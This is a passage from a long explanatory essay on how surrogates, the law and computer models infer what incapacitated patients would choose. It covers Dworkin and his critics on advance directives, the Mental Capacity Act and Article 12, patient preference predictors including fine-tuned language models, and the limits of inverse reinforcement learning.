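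In a later book, *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin argued that considering Margo's benefit leads to the same conclusion. He distinguished *experiential interests*, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, which are interests in having the things one values come about, whether or not one experiences them. Margo has plenty of enjoyable experiences. But she also still has a critical interest in not ending her life with dementia, even though she no longer understands it. Similarly, a sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin thought critical interests mattered more than enjoyment.

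He admitted that this was harsh. By his argument, a patient's earlier decision can give her a right to be refused when she pleads to live. He accepted that doctors might be unable to bring themselves to refuse her, or might have other good reasons not to, but insisted that granting her plea would violate her autonomy.

### The case for the woman in front of the doctor

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had already challenged the priority of earlier wishes in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), which argued that the accepted legal standards for incompetent patients were flawed. A surrogate can affect only what happens from now on. Margo enjoys her days and no longer minds having dementia, so letting her die would serve a concern she has lost and end a life she likes. *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser's direct reply to Dworkin, argued that doctors should sometimes disregard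 directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

Dresser also pointed out that when Margo signed her directive, she didn't know what living with dementia would be like. This is a strong objection to following the directive if she was a healthy person who ticked a box at her lawyer's office, but a weaker one if she had spent five years looking after a husband with the same disease.

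Dworkin's best answer to Dresser is the example of the sailor's boat. People who carry out the wishes of the dead think they are doing it for the dead, so an interest doesn't stop mattering just because its owner no longer feels it. This seems right, but honouring Margo's past interest means ending a life that she is enjoying, while preserving the boat doesn't require anyone to die.

Dresser could make a more radical argument from theories of personal identity on which a person continues to exist only as long as enough of her memory and character continues. If severe dementia breaks that continuity, the woman who signed no longer exists, and she had no right to sign away someone else's treatment. Dworkin conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if this were true. But it would also mean that Margo's savings belonged to a woman who no longer existed and that her children were visiting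 a stranger, which few people who look after a parent with dementia could believe.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan offers a milder version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, Margo remains the same person, but as her psychological ties to her earlier self weaken, each self has less reason to be concerned about the other. McMahan still sides with the earlier self in a case like this, partly because he doubts that someone with severe dementia has a strong interest in continuing to live. Readers of Firlik's description of Margo may disagree.

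### What she still values

Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts more of Dworkin's framework than Dresser does, but disputes his premises that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She argues that Dworkin conflated holding values with being able to put them into practice. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be unable to plan a visit to her grandson because she forgets the plan as she makes it. She may still be sure that family matters, and her surrogate can plan the visit for her.

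Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. A grandmother who values her grandson's happiness thinks she is right to care about it, would think less of herself if she stopped caring, and wants him to be happy even if she never hears about it. A craving for chocolate has none of these features. Jaworska argues that as long as a person can still value things, her surrogate should follow her present values and may set aside earlier ones that conflict with them.

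Carter constructs the best reply on Dworkin's behalf, which compares dementia to a hallucinogenic drug. A man on the drug may announce new values with complete conviction, but nobody would rearrange his life around them. Dementia also alters the mind, so perhaps the values someone has with dementia aren't genuine either. However, the man can disown what he said once the drug wears off, while Margo won't recover and so will never disown her present life.

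A different problem for Jaworska is that Firlik's description shows that Margo enjoys painting, but may not show that she values anything. If she would be equally content with a jigsaw, she may be below Jaworska's threshold, and the argument from values wouldn't apply to her. In later unpublished work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska argues that such a patient's interest in staying alive can still outweigh the earlier self's objection, because a few years of dementia do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the patient stands to lose everything she has. This seems the most persuasive argument for giving Margo the antibiotics, and it relies on how much each outcome matters to her rather than on autonomy.

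### Authentic preferences

Carter would replace both standard rules by asking only what the patient would authentically prefer, given her settled dispositions now. Carter borrows the philosopher John Christman's test, which counts a preference as authentic if the person would not deeply reject it on reflection. Margo can't reflect in this way, so her surrogate imagines her as she is today, with her dementia and her contentment, and adds only the ability to reflect. Carter thinks this Margo would stand by her present life and reject the directive.

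The proposal is most useful when a directive gives reasons. Suppose Margo had also refused attempts to restart her heart. If she wrote only that she didn't want to live with dementia, Carter would be inclined to overrule her. If she added that she didn't want a violent procedure with little chance of success when she was frail, the surrogate could set aside the reason about dementia and still follow this one, because nothing suggests that she now minds pain or risk any less. People who write directives would therefore help their surrogates by explaining their reasons.

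But if Margo could reflect, she might begin to care about her life as a whole again, and might then agree with the directive. Carter accepts that this is possible but thinks it irrelevant, because Margo shows no sign of such a worry and will never regain the capacity for it. This is slightly hasty, since the reflective Margo who approves of the antibiotics will never exist either. The surrogate's actual evidence is that Margo is happy every day and that nothing in her behaviour conflicts with wanting to live. That evidence supports treating her, but it does so equally well if the surrogate simply judges what is good for her.

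### One standard with a long list: the Mental Capacity Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not follow the usual order. In England and Wales, anyone who decides for a person without capacity must act in his best interests, which the Act deliberately leaves undefined. Section 4 tells her how to go about it. She must:

- consider whether he is likely to regain capacity, and when;
- involve him in the decision as far as is reasonably practicable;
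- consider his past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything he wrote while he had capacity;
- consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced him, and other factors he would have considered;
- consult his carers, his attorney and anyone he named, where this is practicable and appropriate.

The government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that the best-interests test is not a test of substituted judgement and that no factor has priority over the others. Yet a surrogate who works through the Act's list of factors will collect nearly everything she would need for substituted judgement. Under the Act, what the person would have chosen counts as evidence, much as Dworkin thought a hypothetical choice should. A surrogate who has followed the Act's steps complies with it if she reasonably believes that her decision is in the person's best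 interests. Because the factors have no fixed weights, two conscientious surrogates could reach opposite decisions about the former cellist who now loves dance bands, and both could comply.

An adult with capacity can make an *advance decision* to refuse a specified medical treatment. If it is valid and applicable, it has the same force as a refusal he makes on the day, and his best interests no longer decide the matter. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, he must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness and state that it applies even if his life is at risk.

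Margo's directive might fail even if it meets those conditions. An advance decision is invalid if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. The Act expressly requires a person to have capacity to withdraw a decision, but its clause on inconsistent conduct doesn't mention capacity, so one could argue that Margo's happy days count. The decision also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which she didn't anticipate and which would have changed her mind. Her contentment may be such a circumstance if she signed because she expected to be miserable, but it probably isn't if she signed because she thought dementia degrading however cheerful it made her.

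Under English law, an advance decision can't cover money. If the man on the telephone had left a note asking his daughter to keep up his December gift, she would have to consider it but would not have to obey it. The Act lets an attorney give to a charity that the person supported, or might have been expected to support, as long as the gift is reasonable for the size of the person's estate. His daughter could therefore probably keep up the gift, unless he needed the money for his care or the power of attorney forbade it. That authority would not let her pay a stranger who claimed to be his nephew.

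### Support instead of substitution: Article 12

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees people with disabilities equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, distinguishes *mental capacity*, a person's skill at making decisions, from *legal capacity*, the right to hold rights and to make decisions that count in law. The committee concludes from Article 12 that everyone has legal capacity and that a state may not remove it because somebody's decision-making is poor.

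This rules out the English Act's test of decision-making capacity. The Committee objects that governments apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rest on the assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured. It wants governments to replace *substitute decision-making* with *supported decision-making*, in which the person decides with whatever help he needs. A friend might explain the options, or a bank might rewrite its forms in plain language. If, after significant efforts, nobody can establish what an adult wants, others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the adult's best interests.

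A one-word correction made the Committee's position stricter. The original text listed three features of substitute decision-making, joined by "and": the law removes a person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker, and the decision-maker follows the person's objective best interests. *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed the "and" to "or". One feature now seems to be enough, so even an attorney whom a woman chose herself would count as a substitute decision-maker if the law required him to decide by her objective best interests.

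The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. The Act also requires people to take all practicable steps to help someone decide before they treat him as unable to, and it protects unwise decisions by people with capacity. The approaches differ when that help fails. Under the Act, if the man on the telephone still can't weigh what he is told about the callers, his daughter may decide for him. The Committee would have her keep supporting him. It would also let the authorities protect him from undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, threat, deception or manipulation. This protection has the advantage of being directed at the callers and needing no finding about his mind. But the Committee also insists on the right to take risks and make mistakes. If the man wants to pay the next caller and also wants to keep enough money to stay in his house, his supporter has to decide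 which wish to put first, and the comment gives her little guidance on how to choose.

Critics also object that some people can't express any will at all. The Committee replies, in part, that others give up too soon. It requires support even for someone whose way of communicating is unconventional or "understood by very few people". This reply works well for the woman who loves warm water. Her sister may be able to tell from her breathing that a room is too loud for her, and a doctor who says she has no preferences probably hasn't consulted her sister. The reply also works for the woman in a coma, because her forty years of choices leave plenty to interpret, though interpreting them is hard to distinguish from substituted judgement.

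It is much weaker for an adult who has been unconscious since birth, or whose responses nobody has ever been able to read. There is no will on record to interpret, so whoever decides will have to think about pain, comfort and health, as under the best-interests standard. A defender of the Committee could say that such people are rare, and that the law for everyone else shouldn't be built around them. That is a fair argument for trying support first, but it doesn't show that the law can do without a best-interests standard. Newborns don't raise this difficulty for the Committee, because the Convention makes the best interests of disabled children a primary consideration.

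### What an agent would have to find out

A former cellist who now hums along to dance bands can't make a decision about his heart valve, so his agent must make it for him. The standard she follows determines what she should look for.

| What she looks for | Who relies on it | What she would ask |
|---|---|---|
| A past choice | Dworkin; the Act's rule on advance decisions | Did he refuse this kind of surgery while he had capacity, with dementia in mind? |
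| A hypothetical choice | Substituted judgement | What would the cellist have chosen for himself in this condition? |
| A present attitude | Jaworska; Carter; the UN Committee | What does he care about now, and how does he react to hospitals and strangers? |
| A benefit | The best-interests standard | Would the operation give him enough good months to be worth the pain and confusion? |

Under section 4 of the Act, she would ask all of these questions and weigh the answers, unless he had made a valid advance decision that applied. His daughter can search his desk for a signed refusal, the nurse can describe how he behaved on his last trip to hospital, and the surgeon can estimate the benefit, but nobody can check what he would have chosen, because he never made that choice.

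## Predicting by computer what an incapacitated patient would choose

Researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' choices by studying patients who can still answer for themselves. They describe an imagined illness to a patient, ask what treatment he would want, and separately ask his wife or daughter to predict his answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

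In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and the doctor thinks he is unlikely to wake. The surrogate has to predict whether he would want anyone to try to revive him if his heart stopped. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life, so we can infer little from the 68% figure about decisions such as choosing a care home or keeping up a gift to charity. Two popular remedies made no difference. Surrogates picked by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and neither did surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

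These studies measure whether a surrogate knows what the patient says now about an illness he doesn't have, so they can't show what he would want once he had it. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of people's own preferences about future medical decisions at only 60% to 80%, so a wife who scores 68% may be about as accurate as her husband's own earlier answers. But she answers the questionnaire calmly, and might do worse under the stress of a real decision.

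Partners also tend to overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland living as couples. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question.

On three questions about medical treatment, partners averaged 1.9 correct answers. In the same sample, 63.3% wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped, 94.6% wanted no life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. A stranger who gave the majority answer to each question would average about 2.2. The comparison is a little unfair to the partners, who could also answer "don't know". Even so, it suggests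 that statistics about other people can predict a person's choices about as well as a spouse can.

### The patient preference predictor

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried this with a single rule. American surveys suggested that most people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. The researchers applied this rule to every patient in some of the scenarios from their review. It matched the patients' answers 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios, even though it used no information about the individual patient, not even age. Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios gave no odds, so the researchers had to sort those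 by whether the wording sounded hopeful.

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, asked whether researchers could build a more refined version, the *patient preference predictor*. It would work in three steps:

1. Survey a large number of people about their traits, such as age, religion, education, health and values, and about the treatment they would want in various imagined illnesses.
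2. Fit a statistical model that relates the traits to the choices.
3. When a patient loses capacity without leaving instructions, enter his traits and his condition, and estimate how likely he is to want each treatment.

Suppose a 70-year-old man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia, and 90% of similar people in the survey would refuse antibiotics in his position. The predictor gives a 90% chance that he would refuse. If doctors always followed the predictor, they would go against the wishes of one in ten such men, without knowing which one.

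Knowing patients' traits improves the predictions less often than one might expect. If a share *p* of a group wants a treatment, the best guess for every member is whatever the majority wants, and that guess is right for a share of the group equal to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The invented figures below describe two groups of equal size.

| Want CPR in group A | Want CPR in group B | Accuracy if everyone gets the overall majority answer | Accuracy using groups |
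|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |

In the top row, the predictor predicts yes for everybody whether or not it uses the traits, so using them doesn't make it more accurate, although a surrogate may still like to know that the chance is 75% rather than 55%. In the bottom row, using the traits changes the prediction for group B.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three uses that Rid and Wendler had in mind for these predictions. Doctors and surrogates could treat the prediction as one thing to discuss, as a weak default to be followed unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default to be followed unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and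 colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want such a tool to play a part if a car accident left them incapacitated.

### A model trained on one person

Critics of the predictor argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires a decision based on her own values. A woman might reasonably object if her doctors withheld treatment because other Methodists of her age would refuse it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version meant to answer these critics. It starts with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Developers would then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection, in this case the patient's emails, posts and medical records, and perhaps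 her answers to questions about treatment. Her doctors could then ask the model what she would choose.

Nobody has tested either kind of predictor on actual decisions for patients who had lost capacity. All existing tests use people who could answer for themselves, or data derived from them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they have not yet completed a detailed prototype of their own proposal or formally tested one.

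Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want CPR. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in a health record, and a third on richer details of people's preferences. They repeatedly fitted the models to four fifths of the sample and tested them on the remaining fifth. All three predicted more accurately than the people's own partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. But in the Swiss couples study, which drew on the same survey, 63.3% of people wanted CPR, so always predicting yes would have been right about that often. By this rough comparison, using personal information improved accuracy by only about seven percentage points, even in the best model.

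*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes a test of GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, generated from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, side effects on health, and cost. After GPT-4 had seen 28 of a patient's answers, it predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 64% with ten sample answers and 53% with five. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, add that results of around 70% come from data in which patients' preferences are much alike. It remains unclear how well the models do when patients' preferences differ, which is when a personalised predictor would be most useful.

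Hardly anyone has answered 28 questions about trading survival against cost. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) expect the most relevant data to be sparse for most people. A personalised predictor would therefore depend mainly on indirect evidence, and the best tests of predicting from such evidence come from outside medicine. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), researchers collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people, and had a small language model predict some of each person's answers from others. The model was right 71.7% of the time, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again, which implies that they did so about 82% of the time.

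Earp and colleagues rely more on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and used the interviews to simulate them. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy, roughly what that study reported, would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the study's 85% is also relative to how often people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time, a simulation that does 85% as well matches their answers 68% of the time, which is the surrogates' score. The questions were different, so this doesn't show that simulations and surrogates are equally accurate, but it removes most of the simulations' apparent advantage.

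The language models in these tests are far behind the best ones now available, which may predict more accurately from the same data. To find out how well language models predict actual patients' choices, Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could make predictions from earlier data, then compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. But a serious illness may change what a patient wants, so her answer after recovery may not be the one she would have given before.

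### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that better models would not fix the problems with personalised patient preference predictors (P4s). Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and left no directive. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed.

Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a message that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family could learn the same from the message itself, and they would also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, which is context that fine-tuning loses. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer,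 using patterns from its general training. That answer may sound like her, so her family could easily mistake an average of other people's views for hers.

Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case. In one example, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and she often said she agreed. Recently she confided to a friend that she was losing her faith, but she kept telling her family what they wanted to hear. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view she had expressed most often.

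Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever*, a program that searches a patient's messages and quotes relevant passages on both sides of the question, with their dates and sources. The patient's relatives and doctors then weigh them. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a search for the patient's views on life support might reveal an affair. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could look at the results first.

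Earp and colleagues treat the danger that a model will fall back on its general training as a technical problem. Developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and only experiments will show how well this works. They also stress that the alternative is often a surrogate who guesses wrong about a third of the time, or no surrogate at all. This is a fair reply to the worry that general training will outweigh what Alice wrote. It does not help if she wrote nothing relevant, because no setting can recover a preference that her data don't contain. A model that reported low confidence in such cases would be less misleading, but her family would still learn nothing from it about her in particular.

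The weaker premise is that her family can simply read any personal evidence that exists. They can read the message to her friend, but a lot of evidence about people doesn't state what they want. Suppose Alice never mentioned life support, but she gave up climbing after one minor fall, put an old dog through three operations to keep it alive, and hated asking her brother for lifts. None of these facts settles whether she would want life support. A relative might read hundreds of messages about such things without knowing what to make of them, but a good model might be able to combine them.

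Marchegiani can object that any link between dogs and life support must come from data about other people, so the answer would no longer rest on Alice's own values. The same objection would apply to her own retrieval system and to most surrogates. In her sample of the system's output, Alice's registration as an organ donor counts as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and an email telling a new colleague that faith matters to her counts as evidence for it, though neither mentions treatment. A sister who predicts Alice's choice from how she felt about asking for lifts also relies on what she knows about people in general.

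We don't yet know whether a model can combine weak clues accurately, and GPT-4's 53% after five direct choices isn't encouraging. The two proposals are also more alike than their proponents suggest. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that explains its prediction by citing an email in which a man called John said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. If the email exists, this is essentially retrieval, but someone should check that it does, because language models can make things up. A retriever could find the passages, a model could make a prediction from them, and the family could see both the passages and the prediction.

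According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, the ethics committee of SIAARTI, an Italian society of intensive-care doctors, warned that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as expressed wishes. Alice, for example, was talking to a friend about the news and may not have thought she was giving instructions to her doctors.

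### Children

A young child has no settled adult preferences for a model to infer. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, conclude that prediction can't support substituted judgement for children in the way it might for adults. They consider predicting what a child will want in the future and using that prediction as one factor in judging what is best for her.

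Wilkinson and colleagues' main example is Hannah, who is 12. Treatment for leukaemia damaged her heart, and without a transplant she will probably die within months. She understands this, refuses the transplant and says she won't change her mind. They based her on a real British girl who did change her mind, had the operation, and said at 18 that she was glad. They think doctors would have some reason to oppose a child's refusal if they knew she would later regret it, and some reason to respect it if they knew she would go on endorsing it. Others think a well-informed adolescent has a right to make her own mistakes, in which case later regret matters much less.

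A prediction about Hannah also depends on the decision it is meant to inform. If she has the transplant and survives, she will probably be glad of it as an adult. If she doesn't, there will be no adult Hannah to approve of the decision or regret it. Wilkinson and colleagues call this the problem of self-reinforcing preferences. It also arises when nobody's life is at stake. A 15-year-old who wants cosmetic surgery might grow up content with her face whether or not she has the operation. Accurate predictions of both outcomes would then give her parents no reason to prefer either.

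For this purpose Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a *digital life model*, which would combine what a person values now with data on how similar people's views changed after similar decisions. They think it is most promising for children who have some ability to decide but lack full capacity. Hannah has opinions and long experience of hospitals, but a model predicting a newborn's adult values would have to rely largely on information about his parents and where they live.

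### Helping people choose in advance

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no guidance, but they would put at least as much effort into getting more patients to leave some. By their account, a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when doctors need an important decision from them. They want digital tools to help people think through their values and record their wishes while they still can. A recorded wish is usually better evidence than a prediction. They also argue, much as Dworkin did about Margo's directive, that a recorded wish is a decision the patient has made, which even a perfectly accurate prediction cannot be.

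Earp and colleagues reply that campaigners have promoted advance directives for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning in advance made patients' care more likely to match their goals. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the mixed record but take it as a reason to build better tools.

One early attempt is ACPAgent, an experimental AI proxy for advance care planning. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* reports that 15 people told the program what they valued and what they would give up for more time, then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to terminal illness with an unresolved family conflict. Each time, they made their own choice before seeing the program's recommendation. Fifteen people are too few to show how accurate such a program would be, but having them choose first was sensible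 because a person who has already decided is less likely to defer to the program.

Earp and colleagues like the suggestion that a predictor fill in a draft advance directive, which the person then corrects and approves. Only that person can judge the prediction, and this lets her do so while she is still able to. But she may accept the draft passively, as many workers keep their employer's pension default. If she is tired and signs it without reading it, her doctors may mistake the computer's guess for her considered decision.

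### Choice, values and benefit

Like Phillips and Wendler, Earp and colleagues would set aside a refusal that came only from a fear of needles, and they want a predictor to reflect the patient's deeper values. That is reasonable, but all the tests so far have scored predictions against people's stated answers. If a patient said she would refuse treatment because of that fear, a model that predicted she would accept it would be marked wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty with people's mistakes.

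Some surrogates doubt that predicting the patient's choice should be the aim. Refolo and colleagues describe a study of 26 experienced surrogates, five of whom opposed using a predictor because they thought decisions should follow the patient's best interests. Suppose a flawless model, trained on the former cellist's letters, predicted that he would have refused the operation on his heart valve because he found dementia humiliating. His daughter would then know what he would have chosen, but she would still have to decide whether refusing was best for him now, when he hums along to dance bands.

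## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

Researchers score a patient preference predictor on whether it predicts the treatment a patient would choose. Inverse reinforcement learning has the more ambitious aim of inferring the goals behind a person's choices, so that a machine can pursue them in situations he never faced. If it worked well, a service could learn what a man cares about from his bank records and then help pick a care home for him, even though he has never picked one before.

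### States, actions, policy and reward

The method describes a person's life as a series of *states* and *actions*. For example, a man passes a betting shop on his way home from work and gambles there every evening. His state includes where he is, what time it is and how much money he has. His actions are to go in and bet or to walk on. His *policy* is the rule for what he would do in every state, including states he has never been in. Each action in each state has a reward. The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards he can expect afterwards, so the value of betting tonight includes the effect on his ability to pay next week's rent.

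In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for the policy that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and works back to the reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and there are a great many. If we ignore the later effects of betting, a reward of 3 for betting and 1 for walking on would explain what the man does, and so would 30 and 10. A reward of zero for everything would also explain it, because then all policies are equally good.

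Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out a reward of zero for everything, but it also assumes that gambling every evening is far better for the man than anything else he might do.

### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always pick the better option, even by their own lights. Most later methods allow for this with a noisy-choice model, in which the chance that someone takes an action is proportional to

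exp(*k* × value of the action).

Here *k* measures how reliably she picks the better option. At *k* = 0 she picks at random, and as *k* grows she comes closer to picking the better option every time. With two options, A and B, the model reduces to

*k* × (value of A − value of B) = ln(share of A choices ÷ share of B choices).

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The right-hand side is then ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), which is almost exactly 1. We can infer from her choices only that *k* times the gap in value is about 1, so we have to assume a value for *k* to get the gap itself.

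| Assumed *k* | Inferred gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | A is better for her |
| 0.5 | about 2 | A is better for her, by twice as much |
| −1 | about −1 | B is better for her |

When *k* is near 0, she picks each option about equally often, whatever their values. At *k* = 0.01, she would pick an option worth 10 more than the other only about 52.5% of the time, so an observer could learn almost nothing about the values from her choices.

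A negative *k* means she tends to pick the worse option. Programmers normally assume that *k* is positive, which is sensible for choices like what to have for lunch. But the record of her choices can't justify that assumption, because it looks the same whether *k* is positive or negative.

The model also treats mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over a long record, but many mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A noisy-choice model could predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong, because their errors all favour smoking.

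### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a program can't work out *k* and everything else about how a person goes wrong from his behaviour alone, however long it watches him.

They split a person into two parts, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. If π is the policy, then

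*p*(*R*) = π.

The noisy-choice model is one possible planner when *k* = 1 and another when *k* = −1. An observer sees only π and has to find both *p* and *R*. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including how the person would act in situations that never arise. More data could not help, because the observer can already predict everything the person would do.

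Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner turns *R* into π. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Since this works for every *R*, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves a person's ranking of options unchanged, so it hardly matters whether the gambler's rewards are 3 and 1 or 6 and 2. An observer can resolve some other ambiguities by watching someone who chooses well act in many different environments. But watching more environments may not help if the observer doesn't know how well the person chooses.

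An agent that doesn't know the reward might hope to limit the damage by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how little this achieves. Define the *regret* of a policy as the difference between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the policy the agent follows, both measured by the person's true reward. Then for any policy the agent follows,

largest regret over all possible rewards ≥ ½ × (largest regret that any policy could have under any reward).

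A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a service must either help the man place his bets or block them, and one of these is worth 1 to him and the other −1. If the service always helps or always blocks, it may have chosen wrongly, and its regret is then 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin each evening, it gets 0 on average when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1, which is half the maximum and the best it can do.

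### Why simple explanations don't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. They then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that have very short programs and fit any behaviour perfectly. For the gambler, the three pairs are as follows.

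| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it implies about him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Produces his behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, so nothing anyone does for him matters |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Gambling every evening is perfect for him |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Gambling is the worst thing he could do, and so is eating breakfast |

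A friend of his would reject all three. She might think he likes the excitement and the company, wants to keep his flat, and overrates his chances once he is in the shop. But her account takes longer to write down. Any pair that reproduces his behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The degenerate pairs are about as short as possible because they add only a few lines to that description.

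Even if the friend's account turns out to be short, another account that is only slightly longer predicts exactly the same behaviour. It reverses the sign of both her planner and her reward, and the two reversals cancel. In this second account, the man wants to lose his flat and dislikes company, and he pursues these aims with every one of his biases reversed. We can't use simplicity to choose between the two accounts, although what he needs from anyone who acts for him would be opposite depending on which is true.

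Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest and the reversed pair is about as long as the original. (In a contrived language, the friend's account could be a single character.) They argue, but do not prove, that any sensible account is much longer than the degenerate pairs. A full account of a person's biases has to include how strong each one is in each situation. In one experiment, after people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, those digits affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

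This part of the argument is less secure, but it isn't needed to show that simplicity fails, because a method that can't tell a man's interests from their exact opposite is inadequate whether or not it would also select the greedy pair.

### Normative assumptions

Despite the theorem, people work out what their friends want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. These assumptions, called *normative assumptions* in their paper, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The friend relies on one when she assumes the gambler does not want to be homeless. An AI service needs such assumptions too, and its designers have to supply them, directly or through its training data. A language model trained on human writing has presumably picked up many of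 them, though most of the writers will have known little about dementia.

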